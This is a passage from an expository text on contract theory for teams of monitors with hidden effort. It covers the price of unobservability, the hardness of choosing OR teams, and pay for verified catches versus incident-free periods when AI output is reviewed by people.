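In their OR example, the price is 19/13, or about 1.46. It occurs at v = 52/9, where a principal who can't observe effort is about to pay its first agent and makes 2.53, compared with 3.69 if it could observe effort. In the AND example, the price is 11/3, at v = 6, where the principal makes 3/8 instead of 11/8. In the running example, it is only 1.26, at v = 48.

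Part of the principal's loss goes to the monitors. At v = 200, hidden effort costs the company 17.7. Of this, 8 is rent for the two reviewers. The other 9.7 is a net loss to everyone combined, because the smaller team misses faults worth an extra 11.7 but saves 2 afternoons of effort. For this reason, Babaioff and colleagues also calculate the ratio for total welfare, which counts rent as a benefit to the monitors. This ratio never exceeds the ratio for profit, and the two are equal in both of their examples.

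For n agents with diminishing returns and equal effort costs, they prove that the price is at most 2n. They also construct a case in which it is at least n/2, so the bound has roughly the right form. For complements there is no bound. Under the AND rule with identical agents the price is

(d/g)^(n−1) + 1 − g/d

which for the probabilities in their example is 3.7 with two agents, 9.7 with three and 81.7 with five. Under the OR rule with the same probabilities, the price falls from 1.46 with two agents to 1.33 with three.

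Despite that fall, hidden effort can still greatly reduce profit if the redundant monitors are weak. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any OR team that never succeeds without effort, as in the running example, profit with visible effort is at most n times profit with hidden effort. Very weak monitors come close to this bound. Suppose ten monitors each catch one fault in a hundred when they work and none when they don't. They almost never catch the same fault, so if v is 305 and the company can see effort, it pays all ten and makes 19.2. If effort is hidden, paying a second monitor would raise expected pay from 1 to 4, so the company can do no better than paying one and making 2.05, less than a ninth as much. Hidden effort therefore reduces profit from a redundant team most when faults are very hard to find.

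When monitors are good and v is high, the price of unobservability has the opposite defect of making a large difference in safety look negligible. When v is a million in the running example, hidden effort reduces profit by less than 0.3%, yet the team misses 1,024 times as many faults as it would if the company could see effort. The ratio is close to 1 because even the smaller team misses only one fault in 1,024. To customers who bear some of the harm from missed faults, the number of misses matters more than the company's profit.

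### Is it worth paying to see effort?

Observing effort usually costs money. Babaioff and colleagues argue from these bounds that the expense is more likely to be worthwhile with complements, because leaving effort unobserved can destroy almost all of the principal's profit. With substitutes the loss is relatively small, so the principal may do better to pay on the outcome alone.

Their own examples point the other way once the loss is in money instead of as a ratio. The most a principal should pay to see effort is the difference between its two profits:

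| Value of success | Worth of seeing effort, OR | Worth of seeing effort, AND |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 50 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 200 | 13 | 1 |

Observing effort is worth more to the principal when the agents are redundant, at every value high enough to make effort worthwhile. Under the AND rule, the gain never exceeds 1, the two agents' total rent. These rents are small because an agent who shirks usually makes the project fail and loses the bonus. Under the OR rule, the principal has to leave both agents large rents or make do with fewer agents. With three agents and the same probabilities, observing effort is worth at most 1.5 under the AND rule and up to 91.5 under the OR rule.

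Under the AND rule, the price of unobservability can be very large because the profit in its denominator can be close to zero. If the two agents succeed only 1% of the time when they shirk, it rises from 3.7 to 76. But this happens when the project's value is about 3.6, which makes it barely worth doing even with observable effort. The principal then loses less than 0.03, equivalent to a few minutes of an afternoon's work.

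The argument of Babaioff and colleagues works if the cost of observing effort is proportional to the profit at stake. A logging system or an auditor is more likely to have a price that doesn't depend on that profit, in which case the amount of money saved matters. For the company with the three reviewers, observing effort would be worth 17.7 per faulty release when v is 200, about 75 when v is 1,131 and about 424 when v is 23,637.

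## Choosing among unequal monitors, and how hard the choice is to compute

The three reviewers were identical, so the company only had to decide how many to pay. Real monitors differ in how often they catch faults and in how much effort costs them, so the company also has to decide which ones to pay. Ten candidates can form 1,024 teams, and thirty can form more than a billion.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) treats finding the best contract as finding the most profitable team, since the cheapest payments for any given team are already known.

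### Profit as one sum and one product

Under the OR rule, the other monitors affect the smallest bonus that makes monitor i work only through the team's miss probability, M. The bonus is w_i / M, where w_i depends on monitor i alone:

w_i = c_i × (1 − d_i) / (d_i − g_i)

If W is the sum of w_i over the monitors who work, their bonuses after a catch add up to W / M, and the company's expected profit is

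(1 − M) × (v − W / M)

Each monitor who joins adds w_i to W and multiplies M by (1 − d_i) / (1 − g_i). The company therefore needs only these two numbers for each candidate.

The choice resembles the *knapsack problem*, in which a hiker with a weight limit picks the most valuable set of items to carry. W corresponds to the weight. It has no fixed limit, but each unit of W costs more as M falls, so a candidate who is cheap in a small team can be very expensive in a large one.

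Suppose a catch is worth 100 and the company has three candidate monitors, none of which catches anything when skimming. A catches nine faults in ten at an effort cost of 1. B and C each catch half, B at an effort cost of 0.1 and C at 0.2. Their values of w are about 0.11, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Team | Catch rate | Total bonus after a catch | Profit, hidden effort | Profit, observable effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
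| B | 50% | 0.2 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| C | 50% | 0.4 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| B and C | 75% | 1.2 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| A | 90% | 1.1 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| A and C | 95% | 6.2 | 89.1 | 93.8 |
| A and B | 95% | 4.2 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| A, B and C | 97.5% | 16.4 | 81.5 | 96.2 |

The company would hire all three monitors if it could observe effort, but with hidden effort it does best with only A and B. Adding C would raise the catch rate by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to the company, but would raise expected pay by 12. Of that, 7.8 would go to C and 4.2 to A and B, whose bonuses would both double.

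Hidden effort also magnifies small differences between candidates. B and C are equally good, but C's effort costs 0.1 more. Choosing C instead of B to work alongside A reduces profit by 0.1 if effort is observable and by 1.9 if it is hidden. The loss is larger with hidden effort because the second monitor changes the outcome in only one case in twenty, so it needs a bonus of 20 times its effort cost.

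### How the best team changes with the value of a catch

As v rises, identical monitors join the best team one at a time, but unequal monitors can also leave it. With the same three candidates, the company should pay B alone when v is between 0.2 and 2.25. Above 2.25 it should drop B and pay A, then bring B back at about 60 and add C at about 481.

If a company places a low value on catches, B is the best monitor because B is cheap. When a catch is worth more, A's better detection rate justifies its higher cost, but adding B to A would not improve detection enough to justify a second bonus. At still higher values, a second bonus is worthwhile, and B is the cheaper of the two monitors that could be paired with A.

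The best team can switch in this way very many times. Suppose three other candidates, D, E and F, catch 1/2, 3/4 and 15/16 of faults when they work, at effort costs of 1, 6 and 60. The best team is then as follows.

| Value of a catch | Best team |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | D |
| 20 to 120 | E |
| 120 to 624 | D and E |
| 624 to 3,040 | F |
| 3,040 to 14,272 | D and F |
| 14,272 to 65,408 | E and F |
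| above 65,408 | D, E and F |

Every possible team is best at some value of v. D, E and F have w values of 1, 2 and 4, and their miss probabilities are 1/2 raised to those powers, or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. Each of the seven teams therefore has a different total, k, with a miss probability of 1/2^k and a W of k. As v rises, the best k goes up one step at a time, so the best teams follow the order of counting in binary: D, E, DE, F, DF, EF, DEF.

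The same construction works for any number of monitors, and it doesn't need monitors that almost never miss, because the miss probabilities can be powers of 0.99 instead of 1/2. Ten monitors can give 1,023 different best teams, and twenty can give more than a million. Babaioff and colleagues had already constructed an example with exponentially many transitions in 2006. A company can't realistically list in advance which team to pay at every value of v, but it may still be able to find a good team for the value it faces.

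### Why the exact answer is hard to find

Emek and Feldman (2009), in *Computing Optimal Contracts in Series-Parallel Heterogeneous Combinatorial Agencies*, prove that finding the best OR team is *NP-hard*. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in a very large class, including many for which people have failed to find one for decades. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which is usually written as P ≠ NP. Emek and Feldman had announced the result in a 2007 discussion paper, *Computing an Optimal Contract in Simple Technologies*, which answered a question left open in the original work on combinatorial agency.

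A special case shows where the difficulty comes from. Say that a monitor has strength s if it misses a fault with probability 0.9^s when it works and always misses when it shirks. Strengths add up, so a team with strengths 7 and 8 misses with probability 0.9^15 when both work. Suppose also that the effort costs make each monitor's w equal to its strength. Then W is the team's total strength, and both M and profit depend only on that total. If v is 532, profit is highest when the total is 15 and falls on either side.

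Suppose there are three candidate monitors with strengths 7, 8 and 10, which correspond to catch rates of 52%, 57% and 65%. The best team is the two weaker monitors, whose strengths add up to exactly 15 and who give a profit of 364.6. A company that starts with the best single monitor and then adds whoever helps most would hire the strongest, then the weakest, and stop at a total strength of 17 with a profit of 358.3. Each hire raises profit, but the company could then do better only by swapping the strongest monitor for the one with strength 8.

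With three candidates anyone can spot the right total. With hundreds, whose strengths have many digits, the company would have to solve the *partition problem*, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. To turn any such list into a hiring problem, treat the numbers as strengths, measured in a small enough unit, and choose v so that profit peaks at half the total. The best team reaches the peak only if an equal split exists. A fast exact method for hiring OR monitors would therefore solve every partition problem. (A complete proof also has to round the probabilities to a manageable number of digits without losing the difference between an exact split and a near miss.)

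The choice would still be hard to compute if the company could observe effort. If effort costs are proportional to strength and the company pays only those costs, profit still depends only on total strength and has a single peak, so the company still has to find a subset of monitors whose strengths add up to a given sum. The difficulty comes from redundancy, because each monitor's worth depends on who else is on the team.

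### Why the AND rule is easier

Emek and Feldman show that the AND rule has a fast exact method. An agent's expected pay under that rule, which is the same in every team, is

a_i = c_i × d_i / (d_i − g_i)

An agent who works multiplies the team's success probability by d_i / g_i, so the principal's profit is v times a product, minus a sum.

The principal can rank the agents by log(d_i / g_i) / a_i, which measures how much success each one adds per unit of pay. The best team consists of everyone above some point in the ranking. Suppose a team includes one agent but leaves out another who ranks higher. If the lower-ranked agent is worth keeping, the higher-ranked one must be worth adding, because agents who all have to succeed make one another's work more valuable. With 1,000 agents, the principal therefore needs to compare only 1,001 teams, including the empty one.

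The best AND team therefore only grows as the project's value v rises. Unlike B in the OR example, no agent leaves and comes back. Unequal agents may join at different values of v, whereas identical agents all join at the same one, but there are never more than n + 1 best teams.

### Getting close to the best OR team

Although the exact OR problem is hard, Emek and Feldman give an FPTAS for it, an algorithm whose profit falls short of the best by no more than any chosen fraction. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in one over that fraction, so making the error ten times smaller multiplies the running time by some fixed power of ten.

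Rounding makes this possible. Among teams with the same miss probability, the one with the lowest W is the most profitable, so a company can ignore the others. It can group teams into narrow bands of miss probability and keep only the team with the lowest W in each band. It goes through the candidates one at a time, adding each to every team it has kept and placing the enlarged teams in lower bands. At the end, it calculates the exact profit of each remaining team and picks the most profitable.

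The method can make a mistake because two teams in the same band may have slightly different miss probabilities. Narrower bands reduce the error but lengthen the calculation. Turning this into a guarantee takes some care, because a small error in M can cause a large proportional error in profit when wages use up almost the whole value of a catch.

In the example with strengths 7, 8 and 10, the whole numbers serve as exact bands. The method keeps at most one team for each total from 0 to 25 and finds the pair that adds up to 15. The partition problem is difficult only when the numbers are so long that the company can't keep a separate record for every total, and rounding shortens them.

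Emek and Feldman also consider teams that combine the two rules, such as several pairs in which one monitor flags a suspicious change and a second has to confirm it. Such a team is *series-parallel*, meaning that one can build it step by step from AND and OR. The guarantee is weaker for these teams because the method may report failure on some of the relevant instances, up to a chosen small share. On the rest, it gets within the chosen fraction of the best profit.

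More complicated arrangements are harder still. In the network model of Babaioff and colleagues, each agent controls one link, and the project succeeds if a path of working links connects a source to a destination. Parallel links follow the OR rule and links in series follow the AND rule, but a general network can cross-connect them. Just calculating the probability that such a network succeeds is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, for which even finding one solution may be difficult.

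Babaioff and colleagues show that choosing the best team is just as hard. They add one agent whose effort makes very little difference, so the principal wants to pay this agent only when v is high enough that everyone else is already being paid. We can calculate the original network's success probability from the value of v at which the extra agent joins, and we could find that value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values if we had a method for choosing the best team. A fast method for choosing teams would therefore also solve the counting problem quickly.

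### When the misses are not independent

So far, a short list of detection rates has been enough to calculate any team's chance of success. If monitors tend to miss the same faults, those rates are no longer enough. The company may need a separate success probability for every possible team, and thirty monitors can form over a billion teams.

Babaioff and colleagues show how hard the choice can be when success probabilities can follow almost any pattern. In their example, one team made up of half the agents has an unusually high success probability, and every other team of that size has the same low one. With twenty agents, a principal may have to ask for the success probabilities of 184,755 teams before it knows which team is best. A principal that already has the full table of success probabilities can check every entry, but the table's length grows exponentially with the number of agents.

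Computer scientists describe the available information by imagining an *oracle*, a device that answers one kind of question at a time. Feldman's survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* defines two:

- A *value query* names a team and returns its success probability.
- A *demand query* puts a price on each agent and returns the team with the highest success probability minus the sum of its prices.

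A company could answer a value query about monitors by testing the team on planted faults. A demand query is much more powerful. Finding the best team when effort is observable is a demand query in which each monitor's price is c_i / v. In general, no small number of value queries is known to be enough to answer a demand query.

How close a principal can get to the best possible profit then depends on how the agents' contributions combine. Dütting and colleagues collect the results for agents who either work or shirk in *Multi-Agent Contracts*. In the table, a "constant share" means a fixed fraction of that profit, however many agents there are.

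| How contributions combine | With value queries | With value and demand queries |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: each agent adds the same amount to any team | As close as desired | As close as desired |
| Submodular: an agent never adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one it contains | Constant share, but not as close as desired | Constant share, but not as close as desired |
| XOS: the team's result is the highest of several additive scores | No constant share | Constant share, but not as close as desired |
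| Subadditive: two teams together never achieve more than the sum of their separate results | No constant share | No constant share |
| Supermodular: an agent never adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one it contains | No constant share | No constant share, unless P = NP |

Each of the first four rows covers a class that contains the classes above it. OR teams are submodular even when their misses are correlated. The AND rule belongs in the last row, so its fast exact method depends on more than workers helping one another.

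Very weak OR monitors are close to the additive case, because they almost never catch the same fault. Choosing an additive team is trivial when effort is observable, since the company can hire every monitor whose contribution is worth more than its cost, but NP-hard when effort is hidden. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from hidden effort, unlike under the OR rule with strong monitors. Suppose each monitor's effort cost is v times the square of its contribution. The cheapest bonuses then add up to v × F, where F is the sum of the contributions, and profit is v × F × (1 − F). Profit is highest when F is exactly one half, so the company again has to solve a partition problem.

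### A constant share of the best profit

For submodular teams, Dütting and colleagues find a constant share by looking for monitors with high marginal contributions, who need smaller bonuses. Part of their argument gives a simple test that a company can apply to any team S that never succeeds without effort. If every member's marginal contribution is at least

√(2 × c_i × t(S) / v)

then the bonuses add up to at most half of v, so the company keeps at least half the value of each catch. The condition limits each bonus to v / 2 times that monitor's share of the team's success probability, and under diminishing returns those shares add up to at most one.

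When v is 200, a team of two of the original reviewers passes the test, since each adds 0.188, more than the required 0.097. A team of three fails, since each adds only 0.047 and the requirement is 0.099. Failing doesn't prove that a team is a bad choice. With three reviewers, the company would still keep 68% of the value of a catch, though it would make less profit than with two.

To find a team that passes the test, the algorithm gives each monitor a price proportional to the square root of their effort cost. It then finds the team with the highest success probability minus the sum of its members' prices. Each member of that team raises its success probability by at least their price, and Dütting and colleagues prove that the team succeeds at least half as often as the most profitable one. The team may still be too large, so the algorithm removes members until the contributions of those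 who remain are high enough to pass.

In the simplified version of their proof, where no single agent matters much and the principal already knows how often the best team succeeds, this guarantees 1/128 of the best profit, or less than 1%. This worst-case guarantee is too low to be a practical target. Its main use is to show that the loss stays bounded however large the pool of monitors gets.

Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023), in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts*, prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm using value queries can always achieve more than 70% of the best profit for submodular teams. Their proof uses teams that can be pictured as redundant monitors. Each monitor always catches the types of fault on its own list and no others, so the team catches every type on at least one list. It is NP-hard to distinguish a pool in which a few monitors cover every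 type from one in which only a much larger team comes close. If all monitors have the same effort cost, the best profit is much higher in the first pool, so a sufficiently accurate algorithm would tell the two apart.

Emek and Feldman's FPTAS needs independent misses, as well as the OR rule, to give an accurate approximation. Once a company has to account for which monitors share which blind spots, it can face the 70% limit even if it knows every list in full.

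Demand queries don't remove the limit entirely. Dütting and colleagues construct a pool in which a fifth of the agents are "good", and getting within about 3% of the best profit requires finding a small team with many of them. No algorithm can do this reliably without an exponential number of queries. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gives a version of the proof that explains why even demand queries fail. Demand queries find teams with high success probabilities, but the good agents succeed no more often as a team than others do. They are more profitable because each one's effort makes more difference, so they need smaller bonuses.

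These limits describe what happens as the number of agents, n, grows, and some of them are of little use for teams of realistic size. For XOS teams, Ezra and colleagues prove that value queries alone cannot guarantee more than 4 / n^(1/6) of the best profit. This bound falls below 100% only when n exceeds 4,096, and it is 40% with a million agents.

### Budgets and more than two levels of effort

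A company may also be limited in how much it can promise its monitors. In the example with A, B and C, a budget of 4 rules out the most profitable pair, which needs bonuses of 4.2, and leaves A as the best choice. If the company cares only about catching faults and has a budget of 17, it should hire all three, although this reduces its profit from 91.0 to 81.5.

Choosing a team within a budget is at least as hard as choosing one without, because a large enough budget doesn't restrict the choice. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) notes that the budgeted problem is therefore NP-hard even for additive teams. With several separate budgets, the paper shows that, unless P = NP, there is no EPTAS, an approximation scheme whose running time is a fixed power of the number of agents multiplied by any function of the permitted error. This also rules out an FPTAS, since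 every FPTAS is an EPTAS.

A constant share is still possible for submodular teams when there is one budget and each agent either works or shirks. Dütting and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* shows that it is also possible without a budget when each agent can choose among many actions. A reviewer might, for example, read the changes, run extra tests, do both or do neither. The paper's algorithm needs demand queries as well as value queries, but its guarantee holds at every equilibrium of the contract it finds, so the principal doesn't need the agents to settle on a good one.

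In the simpler model, reviewers keep working when a colleague stops, but this is no longer guaranteed when they have more actions to choose from. In an example from the same paper, one agent can choose a thorough action that costs 0.24 or a less thorough one that costs 0.1, and a second agent can do a task that costs very little. The reward is 1. If the second agent works, the thorough action raises the chance of success to 1 and the less thorough one raises it to 9/16, so a bonus of 0.32 is just enough to make the first agent choose the thorough action. If the second agent stops, the two actions give success probabilities of 3/4 and 7/16, and the first agent does better by switching to the less thorough one. The chance of success therefore falls from 1 to 7/16 when the second agent stops, although that agent could achieve only 1/4 alone.

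*One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining a budget with extra actions can make even a very poor guarantee impossible. For submodular teams, no algorithm that makes a polynomial number of value and demand queries can guarantee any fixed share of the best result, or even a share that shrinks as the number of agents grows. This holds whether or not P equals NP, and even if only one agent has a third action while the rest simply choose between working and shirking.

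The proof gives that agent a good action and a bad one. The project has at least an even chance of success if the agent takes the good action and almost none otherwise. Paying the agent enough to take the good action when no other agent works would exceed the budget. The payment fits the budget only if one particular half of the other agents also work, because their effort makes the good action more worthwhile. Any other contract within the budget yields almost nothing. With forty other agents there are about 138 billion possible halves, and the queries give almost no information about which is the right one.

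This impossibility applies whether the principal wants to maximise profit, the chance of success or total welfare. It therefore still applies to a company that gives up on profit and tries to catch as many faults as possible with a fixed budget. However, the construction needs a budget below the full value of success. If the principal could promise away the entire value, the good outcome would earn it no profit, and the existing constant-share algorithm for profit would still apply.

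Feldman and colleagues also show that an algorithm can still achieve a constant share with both a budget and many actions if the team satisfies *gross substitutes*. This condition means that raising the prices of some actions never makes the others less attractive in a demand query. The class of such teams lies between additive and submodular, and the algorithm needs only value queries for it. For additive teams, they give an FPTAS in the same setting.

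Redundant monitors are not always gross substitutes, even when each has only one action and their misses are independent. Suppose A is priced at 0.4 and B and C at 0.1 each. The best team is B and C, with a catch rate of 0.75 and a total price of 0.2. If B's price rises to 0.2, the best choice is A alone. C drops out even though its price hasn't changed, because it was useful only when paired with B to replace A. A company whose monitors differ greatly in strength therefore can't assume that the positive result covers its case, but the negative result doesn't show that its case is impossible, since the proof relies on an unusual team built to conceal the right answer.

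### From five monitors to five thousand

The calculation is easy with five candidate monitors, because a spreadsheet can compare all 32 possible teams. Twenty candidates give about a million teams, which a computer can check almost instantly. Forty give about 1.1 trillion, and checking every one starts to become impractical.

A company could have thousands of candidates if its monitors were AI models with different instructions, tools and amounts of computing time. If their misses were independent, the rounding method would still be practical. Suppose there are 5,000 candidates and the company considers teams that miss as few as one fault in 20,000. To keep the accumulated rounding error in M below about 1%, it needs around 5 million bands. The calculation then takes about 25 billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

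Uncertainty about the detection rates is likely to matter more than rounding. In the example with A and B, the company pays B a bonus of 2 because it believes that B catches half of all faults. If B really catches only 40%, B needs a bonus of 2.5 to work and will skim if offered 2. A still works, but the company's profit is 86.2 instead of the expected 91.0, which is less than the 89.0 it could have made by hiring A alone. Paying B 2.5 from the start would have prevented this and cost less than 0.5 extra on average.

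Measuring the rates well enough takes a lot of testing. If the company runs every candidate on the same planted faults and records who catches what, it can estimate the catch rate of every possible team from one set of tests, including the effect of shared blind spots. But bonuses depend on marginal contributions, which are small in a redundant team. The third of the original reviewers changes the outcome in 3 of 64 cases, and estimating that figure with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 2,000 planted faults, while a fourth reviewer would require more than 8,000.

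## Rare faults, quiet periods and shared blind spots

So far we have assumed that every release contains a fault, so catching the fault and avoiding an incident were the same result. Most real releases probably have no fault. Let q be the probability that a release contains one. A release can end in three ways: the reviewers catch a fault, a fault gets past them and causes an incident, or there is no fault and nothing happens.

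A company that can tell these results apart can pay for a *verified catch*, a fault that the reviewers report and somebody else confirms. A company that sees only incidents has to pay for a quiet period instead. Incidents could be all it sees if the reviewers correct faults without recording them, or if the principal is a customer who never sees the internal reports.

### Paying for catches or for quiet

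Suppose one release in 100 is faulty and the company hires one reviewer, who catches three faults in four when reading and none when skimming. Reading turns an incident into a catch in 0.75% of releases. Those are the only releases in which reading earns the reviewer an extra bonus, whether the company pays for catches or for quiet. The smallest bonus that makes reading worthwhile is therefore the same under both schemes:

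1 / (0.01 × 0.75) = 133.3

The schemes differ in how often the company pays the 133. Over 100 releases, a careful reviewer expects to catch 0.75 faults, so paying for catches has an expected cost of 100, or 1 per release. The same reviewer expects 99.75 releases to pass without an incident, so paying for quiet has an expected cost of about 13,300, or 133 per release. The whole difference comes from the 99 sound releases, where the company pays 133 for a result that the reviewer did nothing to bring about.

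For a team, the bonus is c_i / (q × marginal contribution of i), where the marginal contribution is the one for a release that does contain a fault. Monitor i's expected pay is then

- for catches: p_i × q × t(S) = c_i × t(S) / (marginal contribution of i)
- for quiet: p_i × [1 − q × M(S)]

The fault rate cancels out of the first formula, so rarer faults don't change what a given team costs per release. The second formula exceeds the first by p_i × (1 − q), the bonus multiplied by the chance that the release has no fault. When one release in 100 is faulty, the original reviewers cost the following:

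| Reviewers who read | Bonus, each | Expected team pay per release, for catches | Expected team pay per release, for quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 1 | 133 |
| 2 | 533 | 10 | 1,066 |
| 3 | 2,133 | 63 | 6,399 |

Holmström's idea that pay should depend on evidence of effort leads to the same conclusion. A catch shows that the lone reviewer read rather than skimmed, but an incident-free release is weak evidence of effort because it is only 1.008 times as likely when they read as when they skim.

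Even with pay for catches, monitors are less worthwhile when faults are rare, because each release now has only a 1% chance of containing one. The first reviewer is worth hiring when a catch is worth at least 133, and the second when it is worth at least 4,800, both 100 times as much as before. With pay for quiet, the first reviewer is worth hiring only when a catch is worth more than about 17,700. If faults become another ten times rarer, the threshold rises tenfold with pay for catches. It rises about a hundredfold with pay for quiet, because each bonus is ten times larger and yields a tenth as many catches.

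The bonus for quiet periods also depends on how often the company learns of missed faults. If only half of them ever cause an incident that the company notices, this bonus has to double to 267, while the bonus for catches stays at 133.

A deposit would solve most of this. An outside firm could put up 132 per release, lose it if there was an incident, and receive 1.33 if there wasn't. Its expected pay would be 1, the same as when it is paid for catches.

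### Why reliable AI makes human review expensive

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by two of its professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, on people who review AI output. Their main finding, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox, is that a company has to pay its reviewers much more to stay vigilant as the AI's errors become rarer. The company may therefore delay adopting a better system, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system.

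Whether pay has to rise depends on what the company pays for. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats Bastani and Cachon's results as a special case of its theorem about pay that depends only on whether the final output is correct. In its model, an AI assistant makes an error with probability q, and a human reviewer corrects the error with probability d, which rises with the reviewer's effort. The final output is correct with probability 1 − q × (1 − d). This is also the probability of a release without an incident, so the reviewer earns money for every output that the AI got right unaided.

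On that description, pay rises because the company pays when no fault appears. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, expected pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/q. Checking a random sample of outputs doesn't help, because most of the sample is correct without any effort. The theorem doesn't cover pay for verified catches, because a verified catch distinguishes outputs that a person corrected from outputs that were never wrong. A company that pays for catches still has to promise a larger bonus as faults become rarer, but it pays that bonus less often, and its expected cost per release doesn't change.

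Suppose a missed fault costs the company 100,000, and the company can either release code unreviewed or hire one reviewer. Its expected cost per release, counting pay and damage, is as follows.

| Share of releases with a fault | No reviewer | Reviewer paid for quiet | Reviewer paid for catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 383 | 251 |
| 0.7% | 700 | 365 | 176 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 391 | 126 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 519 | 76 |
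| 0.1% | 100 | 1,358 | 26 |

If the company can pay the reviewer only for quiet periods, cutting the AI's fault rate from 0.7% to 0.5% leaves the company worse off, because the reviewer's pay rises by more than the damage falls. Once the fault rate falls to about 0.42%, the company should stop paying for review, and four times as many faults then reach its customers. If it can pay the reviewer for catching faults, a more reliable AI always saves it money, and the reviewer is worth hiring until the fault rate falls to about one in 75,000.

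Other models of outcome-based pay contain the same mechanism. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) studies workers whom an institution judges by whether their tasks succeed. The gain from checking is again multiplied by the AI's error rate, and it is smaller still because a worker who notices an error has to redo the task and may fail. In the model of investment projects in Colliard and Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (2025), better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so the employer has to leave the worker a larger rent. Workers therefore gain from the effect that Bastani and Cachon treat as a problem for the company.

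Wharton recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. This predictability lowers the cost of review. If all the faults in 100 releases fall among ten that the company can identify in advance, the fault rate in those ten is 10% and the other ninety need no review. With pay for quiet, the expected cost of one reviewer falls from about 13,300 to 130. With pay for catches, it falls from 100 to 10, only because there are fewer releases to review.

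These calculations assume that the reviewer knows q. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge how capable an AI system is and divide their effort accordingly. A reviewer who believes that the agent makes a mistake once in 200 releases, when the true rate is once in 100, will reject a bonus of 133 because it seems to be only half of what would make the work worthwhile. The company then has to pay a larger bonus or correct the reviewer's overconfidence in the AI.

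Some experimental evidence suggests that people do less when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed nearly 8,000 résumés, some with algorithmic recommendations whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent more time on each decision, were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and made more accurate assessments. The effect came from experienced recruiters. The experiment varied the quality of the AI but not the pay, so it shows that effort can fall as AI improves but doesn't measure how large a bonus would restore it.

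### One bonus for a long quiet period

A company that can't see catches may not have to pay 133 per release. Yin and colleagues also consider rules that depend on the results of many tasks together, such as a bonus for a perfect month. They prove that for risk-neutral reviewers, expected pay still has to grow without limit as faults become rarer, but possibly only as fast as log(1/q). When the fault rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, 1/q grows a hundredfold but log(1/q) only doubles.

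The proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every possible fault rate. A company that roughly knows its fault rate can do better by choosing a period long enough that at least one fault is likely. The figures below show the cost of a bonus for a whole period without an incident, with one reviewer and one faulty release in 100.

| Releases in the period | Bonus for a quiet period | Expected pay per release |
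|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 133 |
| 10 | 141 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 242 | 1.89 |
| 400 | 1,145 | 1.05 |

A reviewer who skims all 100 releases has a 37% chance of a quiet period, while one who reads them all has a 78% chance. The bonus of 242 makes up for the full 100 afternoons of work and also deters skimming only some of the releases. If faults become ten times rarer, the company can make the period ten times longer and pay about the same per release. For two redundant reviewers, one bonus per 100 releases costs about 11.7 per release in total, close to the 10 the company would pay for catches.

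The weakness of long periods is that a reviewer loses the bonus after the first incident and then has no reason to go on reading. If incidents come to light immediately, the bonus for 100 releases has to rise to about 283, because a reviewer near the start knows they may lose all of it through bad luck. Even then, the reviewer leaves about 11 of the 100 releases unread on average. The company could avoid this by keeping incidents secret until the period ends, but customers who have just lost money are unlikely to stay quiet. A reviewer would also have to wait much longer for any pay, and a risk-averse reviewer would want a larger bonus.

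As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's output, so that the reward for effort depends on how often the company plants them rather than on how often the AI fails.

### False alarms

Paying for catches works only if somebody verifies them. The OR model omits this problem because its monitors can miss a fault but can't report one that isn't there. In practice, a false report takes a minute to write. If the company pays for every flag, a reviewer earns as much by flagging a random line as by finding a real fault, so even a large bonus gives reviewers no reason to read what they're reviewing.

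Even small errors in verification matter when the bonus is large. Suppose whoever checks the flags wrongly confirms one invented flag in 100. A reviewer who reads a release and finds nothing should then invent a flag, because there is a 1% chance that it earns 133. The company can still make reading worthwhile by raising the bonus slightly, to 134.7. But expected pay rises from 1 to 2.3 per release, and somebody has to check a flag on every release, even though almost all of the flags are invented.

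The company can stop this by paying the reviewer about 1.35 for reporting no fault, which is what an invented flag is worth to the reviewer. Expected pay remains about 2.3 per release, but the people who verify flags save almost all of their time.

Even with perfect verification, a reviewer who has only skimmed a release can list twenty suspicious places and hope that the fault is at one of them. If the list includes the fault a quarter of the time, g rises from 0 to 1/4, and the expected pay needed to keep a lone reviewer reading rises from 1 to 1.5. For a team of three, it rises from 63 to 94.5. Limiting the number of flags per report would reduce the required pay, but it might also lead a careful reviewer to leave out a fault they were unsure about.

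A company that pays reviewers a bonus for periods without incidents doesn't have to verify their flags, but it can still get false alarms if reviewers can stop a release. Code that never reaches customers can't cause an incident, so a reviewer who blocks everything collects the bonus every time without reviewing any code. To prevent this, the company would have to charge reviewers for the delays they cause or let someone else decide what to release.

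Paying reviewers 133 per catch also lets them profit from the agent's mistakes. A reviewer who spots the same mistake every month therefore has a reason not to tell the developers how to prevent it.

### When two monitors see the same thing

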